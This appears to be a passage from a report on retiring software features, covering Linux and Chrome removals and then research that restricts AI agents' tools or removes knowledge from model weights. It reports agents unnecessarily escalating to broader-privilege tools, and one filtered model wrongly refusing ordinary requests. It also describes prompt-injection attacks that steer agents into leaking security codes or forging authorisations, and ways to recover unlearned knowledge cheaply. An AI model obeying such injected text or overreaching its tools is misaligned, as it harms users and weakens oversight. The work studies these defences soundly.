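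In April 2026 Linux developers removed a large amount of code by hand. On 21 April Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, proposed deleting the protocols that let radio amateurs exchange data over the air. In the patch message, *net: remove ax25 and amateur radio (hamradio) subsystem* (2026), he wrote that the code had long attracted bugs and that nobody had volunteered to help with an influx of AI-generated bug reports. Others proposed deleting drivers for old network cards and the code for ISDN and ATM, two older telecoms technologies. The Linux news site LWN.net, in *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* (2026), described the deletions as an alternative to dealing with the growing number of security reports from language models.

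Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, accepted the deletions within days. Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks regressions in Linux, listed what version 7.1 had dropped: the ISDN code, amateur radio, a modem protocol called CAIF, older ATM code, and several drivers, including the one for 3Com's 3c509 network card. The change removed 138,161 lines, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* (2026). According to Phoronix's *Linux to drop ARCnet support for old ISA PCMCIA hardware*, version 7.2 was expected to drop support for old cards that used ARCnet, an early type of network.

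The developers' messages suggest that they removed the code mainly to save reviewers' time. In a summary preserved in Torvalds's record of the merge, Kicinski called the code a long-standing burden. He complained that an automated testing system kept finding bugs in it and that beginners kept trying to fix them. He wrote that surviving the "LLM-pocalypse" would require either finding a dedicated owner for the code or removing it.

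It is harder to tell whether the reports described real flaws. When asked about outstanding security reports against the deleted code, Leemhuis said they might only be reports of possible vulnerabilities that nobody cared enough to check. At least some of the bugs seem to have been real, because in May a radio amateur, Bernard Pidoux, told Kicinski that he had fixes for the radio code and had tested them on actual hardware. But sorting true reports from false ones takes expert time, which the maintainers lacked. In the decision rule given earlier, AI had therefore raised the upkeep, u, whether or not it changed the chance of attack, p.

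The maintainers did not know how many people still used the amateur radio code. Kicinski wrote that somebody had objected whenever they discussed deleting it, and that he could never tell whether the objectors used the code or were merely nostalgic. He thought most radio amateurs had moved to programs that do the same job outside the kernel. ICQ Podcast's *Linux Kernel Drops AX.25 and Amateur Radio Subsystem Support*, written for radio amateurs, reports that one such program, Direwolf, does not need the kernel's support.

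Linuxiac's *Linux May Drop Legacy 3Com, AMD, and Xircom Ethernet Drivers* reports that, while the driver removals were still a proposal, one person replied that several hundred industrial PCs depended on a driver called 3c59x and that their operators updated them to a current kernel about once a year. Phoronix's list of the main drivers removed does not include 3c59x. Krzysztof Kozlowski, who used to maintain the code for NFC, the short-range radio in contactless cards, wrote in the discussion under Leemhuis's post that this code was also about to be removed when he prompted somebody else to take it on.

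Daniel Palmer, a developer, objected on the kernel mailing list that the drivers were being removed before users had had enough time to come forward. Torvalds (2026) answered in *Networking deletions for 7.1* that there would never be enough time, and that developers could easily bring back a driver if it turned out to have actual users. Andrew Lunn, who had written the removals, added that this would simply mean reverting the patch, ideally with a named volunteer to maintain the driver.

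This assumes that users find out. A critic replying to Leemhuis pointed out that people with old hardware rarely follow the kernel mailing list and may not learn of a removal until a year or more later, when the new kernel reaches their distribution. He expected some to stay on an old kernel and miss security fixes. If so, removing a driver protects people who never used it but leaves those who did more exposed than before. Leemhuis replied that developers had reversed several earlier removals without much trouble, and that anyone who depends on unusual hardware should test new kernels early.

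Deleting code from version 7.1 also doesn't help machines that run earlier versions. Leemhuis wondered whether those versions might stay as they were until somebody, well-meaning or not, went through the reports and found a real flaw.

Kicinski moved the radio code out of the kernel into a separate public repository and said it could return to the kernel if somebody cleaned it up. In May, Pidoux offered his fixes there. A radio club that needs the code can still build it, but must do the work and accept the risk itself.

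### Chrome and XSLT

XSLT is a language from 1999 for turning data in the XML format into something readable, usually a web page. Google's Chrome browser runs it with a library called libxslt. In October 2025, Chrome developer Mason Freed's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) proposed removing XSLT from Chrome. Freed described libxslt as a complex, ageing C library, which makes it prone to memory-handling errors that can let an attacker run code. It had no maintainer for about six months of 2025, and any web page could feed it data. He argued that every Chrome user bore this risk for a function that hardly any page needed.

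Published figures for XSLT usage differ. A website can use XSLT by calling XSLTProcessor from a page's JavaScript, or by including an instruction in an XML file that tells the browser which XSLT stylesheet to apply. Freed put the use of XSLTProcessor at 0.01% to 0.1% of page loads, with an average of about 0.05%, and the use of the stylesheet instruction at around 0.001%. Five days later, Freed and Röttsches (2025), in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, told web developers that about 0.02% of page loads used XSLT in any form.

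The 0.05% figure is probably an average over a long period, and 0.02% a more recent reading. Freed called the first series volatile, and 0.02% lies within its range. Chrome's developers normally feel free to remove a feature when it is used in 0.001% of page loads, and XSLT use was 20 to 50 times that level. Freed acknowledged this and argued that the security gain justified an exception.

He also estimated that about 75% of the sites that set off the counter did not look broken without XSLT. Of the rest, 82% worked again once he added a single line to load a polyfill, which is JavaScript that replaces the missing function. If page loads break in the same proportion as sites, and 0.05% of page loads use XSLT, then 0.0125% of all page loads would break if site owners did nothing, and about 0.002% would break even if every owner added the line. If 0.02% use XSLT, those figures fall to 0.005%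 and 0.0009%. Without action by site owners, breakage is therefore above the usual threshold on either published usage figure. If every owner adds the line, it is below the threshold only on the lower figure.

Chrome planned to phase out XSLT over nearly two years. It began to show warnings to developers in October 2025 and declared XSLT deprecated in version 143 that December. Test versions were to switch it off in March 2026, but the reviewers who approved the plan asked for that step to come sooner, because it would reveal breakage that the counters had not recorded. Websites that needed more time could register for an exemption, and administrators could set one for their company's computers. XSLT was due to be removed for everyone else in version 155, on 17 November 2026, and the exemptions were due to end with version 164 in August 2027.

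Freed reported that the developers of the Firefox and Safari engines supported removing XSLT, and that most web developers who commented in public opposed it. Some of them use XSLT to make a news feed readable when someone opens it in a browser by mistake. One told the Chrome developers that he had a simple static site and saw no other way to do this. Chris Harrelson, one of the reviewers, suggested the polyfill. The developer then asked why Chrome could not load it automatically, and Harrelson replied that building it into the browser and maintaining it would be much harder than it seemed.

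Equipment such as network-connected meters is a harder case. Some of these devices produce readings in XML and rely on the visitor's browser to format them, and it may be impossible to update their software. Freed and Röttsches recommend a browser extension, so each person who reads the device has to install something because of a decision about web security.

Chrome's developers took a different approach to libxml2, the more widely used library that Chrome uses to read XML. Researchers had reported severe flaws in that library too. Freed and Röttsches say that Chrome will keep XML and replace libxml2 with a new library in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a commenter asked whether XSLT could return if somebody rewrote it the same way, Freed said that this was not the plan. The two libraries had similar flaws, so XSLT was no more dangerous than XML, but its low use made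 a rewrite harder to justify.

### What carries over to AI systems

Of an AI assistant's capabilities, its tools most resemble network drivers. Each tool has clear boundaries, the company can log every call to it, and reconnecting it is about as easy as reversing a Linux patch. Like ioctl, a connector that bundles 30 operations will look heavily used even if staff use only two of them. The company should therefore count calls to each operation, and may be able to switch off the other 28 while keeping the connector.

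API functions are more like XSLT, in that the company can count requests, warn customers and grant extensions. But the company may not be able to offer a polyfill, which is code that reproduces the retired feature. Chrome's developers could offer one because XSLT is a fixed set of rules that anyone can reimplement in JavaScript. Customers cannot rebuild a function that depends on access to the internals of the company's model. They also cannot keep using an old version after the company shuts it down, whereas Linux users can stay on an old version.

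Skills in a model's weights lack most of what made these removals manageable. Nobody has marked where a skill begins and ends the way the kernel's developers marked features with build options. The company can't directly count how often a model uses its knowledge of Perl, so it has to infer use from the content of conversations. The debloating tools did badly at removing working features even from ordinary programs, where engineers can at least read the code and compare its behaviour before and after. Those results are a reason to expect trouble with weights, but they don't measure how much.

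A company can apply Kicinski's condition, that code must have an owner or be deleted, without counting uses or estimating the chance of attack. It could ask who would investigate a bug report about each of its assistant's tools, and start its review with the tools for which nobody can name a person. The industrial PCs show why it should then announce the list of those tools where users will see it, and wait for replies.

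## Experiments that restrict the tools an AI agent can use

Tools are also the easiest capabilities to experiment on. A researcher can remove one from an agent, rerun the same task and attack, and compare the results. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly through task-level hiding, which returns the tool when another task needs it. None deleted a tool permanently and then observed how users and attackers responded, so their results are better evidence about when to show a tool than about whether to retire it.

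### Choosing tools before reading untrusted text

Much of this work uses a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives an agent 74 tools across four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank, and travel booking. The test includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending the user's security code to a stranger. The researchers hid instructions to pursue the attacker's goals in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

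After each run, a program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine what the agent did. The researchers report utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. They also report the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

One defence they tried was a simple tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model looks at the user's request and the full list of tools, and picks the ones the task needs. It can then use only those. If the user wants a summary of his email, the model can keep just the tool that reads email, so it cannot obey a hidden instruction to send something.

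Without a defence, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 48% or 58% of cases, depending on the experiment. The filter cut this to 7.5%. The agent also completed more ordinary tasks under attack, 56% instead of 50%. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that in many cases the user's task only required reading, while the attacker's goal required a tool that writes or sends.

In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. An agent that has to answer an email needs the send tool, so the filter leaves it in place. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example when the user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. The researchers also describe an attack they did not test, in which hidden text tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task that brings the right tool back. Deleting the tool,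 rather than hiding it, prevents this attack.

These results are from 2024, and success rates against newer models may be very different. Researchers still use the test, and a later version, *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal data in bulk or run code through a terminal.

### Checking each risky call

The 2024 filter chooses tools once per task. AgenTRIM, which Betser and colleagues published in January 2026, chooses again at every step.

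AgenTRIM first inventories an agent's tools, because the developer's list may be incomplete or out of date. A program searches the agent's code for possible tools, prompts the agent to use each one, and checks the log to see whether the tool ran. A model then writes a new description of each tool based on what the tool did, which also removes any misleading text in the old description. On 500 test agents built from a pool of 20 tools, this process found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

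Next, a model labels each tool. By default, tools that only read are low-risk, and tools that make lasting changes are high-risk.

During a task, the agent proposes the calls it wants to make next. If they are all low-risk, it sees every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it sees only the tools it proposed. If the agent proposes a mixture, it sees the low-risk tools and must propose the high-risk calls again at a later step. A second model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge sees only a short summary of the request and the progress so far, not the agent's reasoning.

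An agent that proposes a payment gets the payment tool, so the exposure rule alone would not stop a hijacked agent. The judge has to detect that the payment is unrelated to what the user wanted. More attacks succeeded when the researchers switched the judge off, so some of AgenTRIM's protection comes from supervising tool use instead of hiding tools.

Betser and colleagues compared AgenTRIM with the defences from the original AgentDojo paper, using GPT-4o throughout.

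| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Tool filter from 2024 | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| Detector for injected text | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| Markers around tool output | 69.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate, and its utility was close to the best. But the higher utility does not show that agents work better with fewer tools. Agents in this test often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and AgenTRIM's running summary prompts them to move on. Utility fell significantly when the researchers removed the summary. The 2024 filter, which does little except shorten the tool list, lowered utility by about 8 points.

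Betser and colleagues also report that AgenTRIM balances safety and utility better than four newer defences, CaMeL, MELON, Progent and AgentArmor. The comparison is rough because they took most of the figures from other papers, in which the attack success rate without any defence ranged from 17% to 51%. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and costs about twice as much.

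Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same instruction, which was to visit a certain web page. AgenTRIM labels the web-reading tool low-risk, so the judge never reviewed the call, and the attack worked about half the time in the 21 Slack tasks. The old filter did better in the Slack setting, where 4.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.7% under AgenTRIM. Web-reading tools can also send data out, so the low-risk label could lead to data leaks in a real product.

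Overall, the agent used about a quarter of the tools available to it. It used every high-risk tool it was shown, because AgenTRIM shows only the high-risk tools that the agent has proposed. The unused tools were therefore low-risk ones, which AgenTRIM leaves visible on purpose. Utility fell substantially when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, so keeping the low-risk tools visible was useful. The one-quarter figure describes use within a task, so it does not mean that a company could delete three-quarters of its tools.

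In another experiment, the researchers wrote policies that required a safety tool to accompany certain actions, then withheld the safety tools. The ordinary agent took the actions anyway every time, while AgenTRIM always declined. A company that deletes an idle safety function therefore needs to know whether its agent will act without it or decline to act.

### Withholding a tool until somebody authorises it

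Iyer and Babu use fixed rules instead of a judge in Risk-Aware Causal Gating, their system from June 2026. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it establishes, its cost, its risk tier, and any authorisation it requires. The tiers are weighted 0, 1 and 4, as in their attack-surface measure. They chose 4 so that one irreversible action would count for more than two reversible ones.

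The software searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the user's goal. In the experiments, the cost of a chain was

number of steps + λ × (sum of the risk weights)

where λ expresses how strongly the operator wants to avoid risk. If λ is 2, one step with a high-risk tool costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software prefers any chain of up to eight read-only steps. If λ is 0.5, the risky step costs only 3, and a safe chain of four steps loses to it.

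The model receives only the next usable tools on the chosen chain. A medium- or high-risk tool is included only if every authorisation in its contract is already among the established facts. The user's confirmation or a message's verified metadata can establish an authorisation, but the free text of an email or file cannot.

Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. At first the system has only the folder and Dana's name, so it gives the model the search tool. Once the search finds the message, the model gets the tool that reads it. The send tool is already on the chain but stays hidden because nothing has confirmed the recipient. Reading the message confirms the recipient from its metadata. The model then gets the drafting tool and, once a draft exists, the send tool. If the user had asked only for a summary, the chain would have ended after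 the message was read, and the model would never have gotten the send tool.

Iyer and Babu built a test with 100 tools and 80 tasks designed to make a risky tool look attractive before anyone has authorised it. They first used a simple program in place of a model, and the program carried out every injected instruction for which it had a tool.

| What the agent sees | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Attack success rate |
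|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten tools that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tools on the shortest chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The keyword list hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still available when he needed it. Gating left about as many risky tools visible on average as the shortest chain did, but it stopped all the attacks that the shortest chain had missed. A company that reported only how many tools it had hidden would therefore overrate the keyword list and underrate gating.

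They then let seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon choose the tools. For every model, attacks succeeded 25% of the time with the shortest chain and never with gating. The models probably all got the same results because they had to pick from very short lists, so the results are weak evidence of how cautious the models are. The 25% rate also follows from the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut.

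A system could stop every attack by hiding every tool, so Iyer and Babu also measured over-blocking, which means hiding tools that a task needs. With λ at 2, the next tool the task needed was visible at 94% of steps, and no task failed because the system hid a needed tool. With λ at 0.5, the software selected the dangerous shortcut, could not get authorisation for it, and failed half of the tasks that required authorisation.

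When injected text could forge the authorisation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without gating. The system also does not control how the model uses a tool once it is visible. Reading Dana's email unlocks the send tool, but the email could contain the attacker's text, which might lead the model to send the reply to a different address. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they do not prevent such attacks. They also wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and have not yet tested the system on AgentDojo.

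### How often agents call a tool and whether they need it

A contract is useful only if its author knows which tools a task requires. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, worked this out by experiment. They took 325 tasks and 160 tools from AgentDojo and two other tests, hid tools from agents in simulated environments, and ran the tasks again. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as

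P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

where P is a probability. There are far too many combinations of tools to try them all, so they used 512 runs on each test to train a model that predicts success with any given set.

In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and report the bug. It succeeded in 93% of runs with all its tools, 5% without the tool that reads cloud files, and 8% without the tool that creates bug reports. Removing the terminal, which can run any command, made no measurable difference, even though the agent had called it in 31% of runs. Without the terminal, the agent used the cloud-file tool to read a copy of the logs.

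Counting calls would therefore have kept a powerful tool that the task did not need, and it can also remove one that a task does need. When Luo and colleagues replaced the removal experiments in their system with call frequencies, task success fell from 78.2% to 69.5%, and the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the best starting point rose from 15.9% to 31.2%. They explain that relying on call frequency removes tools that agents seldom call but need, and keeps dangerous ones that agents call out of habit.

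PRISM's complete system sorts tasks into about seven roles and fixes the tools for each role before a session starts. A role has about ten tools on average, compared with 46 without restrictions. The agents' success rate was 78.2%, which was not significantly different from the 79.4% they achieved with all the tools. The agent took at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of 486 AgentDojo attacks, compared with 58.2% when it had all the tools.

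Fixed roles are closer to permanent removal than AgenTRIM's step-by-step choices, but a tool missing from one role may still belong to another. A company could delete any tool that no role needs, but it might delete one that users need if its test tasks don't cover every use. Kurmus and colleagues faced a similar risk when they traced a web server for 17 minutes to decide what to leave out of its kernel. Luo and colleagues warn that their simulated environments return a narrower range of results than real ones, and that the roles will become outdated if users bring new kinds of task. In the 6.8% of sessions where it was unclear which role applied, their system asked the user to approve the extra tools.

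### Agents that choose a more powerful tool than they need

The log-reading assistant switched to a narrower tool when it lost its terminal. The danger described earlier is the opposite, that an agent without a narrow tool will use a broader one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related situation in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using a test called ToolPrivBench.

Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent six tools that can do the job. Three are narrow, with only modest powers, and three are broad, with more power than the task requires. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for instance with connection errors. They counted how often, within five turns, an agent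 used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%. Models released since then may do better still.

About 90% of GPT-5.2's unnecessary escalations to a broad tool came after at least one narrow tool had failed. It chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This indirectly supports the worry that agents will replace a deleted narrow tool with a broader one. Yang and colleagues tested only errors, not missing tools, and an agent that never had the narrow tool may behave differently.

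General safety training did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of broad tools. It made two small models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the rate of unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Telling models to prefer narrow tools reduced such use, but less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

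### Whether shorter lists make agents more accurate

Several later studies are consistent with GitHub's gain of 2 to 5 percentage points from shortening Copilot's tool list. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw every tool chose the right one 92.4% of the time when there were 15 tools, but only 78.2% when there were 640. On another set, the descriptions of 752 tools exceeded the model's input limit. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy falls by 10 to 16 points when a model sees 100 tools instead of 10.

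Long tool lists also make agents slower and more expensive to run. The same paper cites a case from Anthropic in which descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) before the user had asked for anything. In a live trial, GitHub found that its shorter list saved an average of 400 milliseconds per reply.

The best number of tools to show an agent depends on the request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program at Meta to choose that number each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these variable lists, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. But a short list can leave out the right tool. In one test, on hard requests where the search software ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, a fixed list of five never included it,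 while the variable list included it 16.7% of the time.

Giving an agent fewer tools can improve or reduce its performance, depending on the test. *TRACER* (2026) found that three of four models chose more accurately from 5 tools than from all 128, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points. On a banking test, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points higher with the full set than with the best short list.

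Rare use probably doesn't make a tool distracting. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributed this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. If that is right, a developer who wants accuracy should merge similar tools, including popular ones, and a rarely used tool that resembles no other may do little harm.

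The instructions around the tools matter too. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes replacing the code reviewer's own search tools with ones shared across Copilot products. The reviews got worse until engineers changed the workflow around the new tools.

### From hiding a tool to deleting it

Developers who want better accuracy have a reason to hide tools but little reason to delete them, because a model can't be distracted by a tool it does not see. Deleting a tool also makes it unavailable when the model does need it. In GitHub's benchmarks, a fixed default list contained the tool the model needed 69.0% of the time, while software that chose tools to suit each request had it ready 94.5% of the time. When the fixed list lacked the needed tool, Copilot could still open the other groups of tools. If GitHub had deleted those groups, Copilot would have had to find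 another way to do the work or give up.

The security results are also hard to apply to deletion. Debenedetti and colleagues gave AgentDojo only the tools that its ordinary tasks require. Deleting any of them would probably make some task harder or impossible, so the test is a poor model of a product that has accumulated unused functions. Its standard attacks are also fixed in advance. The researchers advise against judging a defence by these attacks alone, because a real attacker would study the defence and adapt.

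For a rarely used tool, the security that deletion adds to hiding depends almost entirely on how often the filter shows the tool by mistake. A rough calculation illustrates this. Staff use the imaginary office assistant's mailbox-forwarding tool in 10 of 200,000 sessions a month. A perfect filter would show the tool only in those 10 sessions, so deleting it would protect just 10 more sessions and take the tool away from the people who need it. If the filter also wrongly showed the tool in 1% of the other sessions, deletion would protect about 2,000 more. An attacker who can forge the authorisation in a system like Iyer and Babu's may also be able to cause such mistakes, restoring the tool in any session where the model reads his text.

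## Experiments that remove knowledge and skills from the model itself

An AI office assistant that has lost its mailbox-forwarding tool may still be able to write a script to forward the mail. The developer has to change the model's weights to remove that ability. Several groups have tried this, mostly with knowledge of biology and medicine, and measured what else the model lost and how much further training it took to bring the skill back.

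### Why a skill cannot be deleted like a tool

Nobody can say exactly where a skill begins and ends in a model's weights, and the text that taught it can be just as hard to identify. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. A developer who wanted a model without French would have had to find those phrases too.

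Skills also share parameters and background knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer removes only the text about weapons from the training data, the model may still learn enough from the rest. Removing enough biology to prevent that could make the model useless to biologists. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled and accept that weakening one may unavoidably harm the other.

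Unlearning can also leave the information in place. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts from the set, which couldn't be guessed from the retrained ones. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining hadn't taught them these answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

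### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on topics related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version, used only for the final stage, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

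O'Brien and colleagues tested for dangerous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss in unrelated skills, but warns that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

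The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, but they expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, and note that the research datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make.

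The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could restore some of the missing knowledge. In that case, the user could also have searched for it themselves.

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to filter individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, the subject closest to it. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology less than dropping documents did. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left medical ability at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for dropping documents. Scores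 on two sets of medical exam questions fell to around chance, and one filtered model said that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Ability in biology fell slightly, and other subjects showed no noticeable damage.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of medicine could learn to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

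Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for specialised models that make predictions about proteins, with up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more performance on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed. But a single family of viruses accounted for over three quarters of the loss in one main test, so the filter had much less effect on other families. Retraining restored the lost performance of even the largest model for about $80 of computing.

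### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Filtering works only as well as the labels that mark which text to remove. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate missing labels by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns. Every training example produces small corrections to the weights, called gradients, which can normally change any part of the network. Cloud and colleagues blocked some of these corrections so that examples on a chosen topic mainly changed a reserved group of neurons, and they deleted that group after training.

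They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 words and word fragments related to virology as labels. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with a little more general training and then retrained it on two virology examples, which is a very mild attack. Loss was then 0.18 higher than at the start on virology, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The effect also held for virology text when they left the 20 labelled items out of the calculation.

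*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version of the method, called selective gradient masking. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

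With its reserved part deleted, the masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover biology, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology after training. A model trained on strictly filtered data, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same 350 steps, and one trained on data with only biology removed needed 325. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds as much as the original training set contained, so the attacker was close to teaching the subject afresh. The masked model kept more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model, but less than the one that had lost only biology articles. Its general knowledge was slightly worse than a normal model's, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

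Masking helps most when labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the rest knew only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from about 1 million tokens. The reserved part already handled Spanish, so most of the learning from the unlabelled text happened there.

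In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can independently switch each one on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. When half the training data had no labels, the model with modules removed was as good at the removed subjects as a normal model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

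Sixty percent is a lot of ability to remain in a subject that the developer tried to remove. However, Roland and colleagues found that, with full labels and models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models learned relatively less of the removed subjects. They do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their retraining tests assumed an attacker with only about half a million tokens.

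They present the modules as a form of least privilege, in which a developer switches on the virology module only for customers who need it. This resembles approving selected users more than deleting the capability, because the developer keeps the module. A developer that publishes the weights can remove the module first.

### Unlearning in a finished model

For an existing model, unlearning takes less computation than filtering or routing because the developer does not have to retrain the model from scratch. One common method, representation misdirection, trains the model a little further so that its internal activity on the unwanted topic becomes close to random, while its activity on other text changes little.

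Unlearning dangerous knowledge can severely damage safe knowledge close to it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested five unlearning methods on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The tests included 100 safe biology questions and 100 safe cybersecurity questions, written for the study, that were technically close to the dangerous ones. Before unlearning, the models answered at least 98% of the safe biology questions correctly. Afterwards, they answered between 26% and 67% correctly, depending on the model and method.

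Broader exams can miss this. After representation misdirection, one model lost only about a point on a general exam, but its score on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote the biology and cybersecurity questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones, so some of the biology questions may be faulty. On the cybersecurity questions, the larger model's score fell from 97% to between 25% and 77%.

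Diamant and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to draw out the unlearned knowledge. In the larger model, two methods had each cut accuracy on the dangerous biology questions to about 25%, the level of guessing. Under attack, accuracy rose to 60% with one method but stayed at 28% with the other, representation misdirection. However, representation misdirection had also lowered the model's general exam score from 60% to 40% and left it with the lowest score of all on the safe biology questions. It may have resisted the attack partly because it had removed so much of the model's knowledge.

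Unlearning lasts longer if the developer then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the new model learns the unlearned model's behaviour but not the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. They reduced the compute needed by starting the new model as a copy of the unlearned one with random noise added to its weights.

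Suppression can also begin during the original training. *DETER* filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, it trained the model for one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. It compared the result with other methods in models of about 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Added loss on medical questions (intended) | Added loss on biology questions (unintended) | Medical text needed to undo the removal |
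|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

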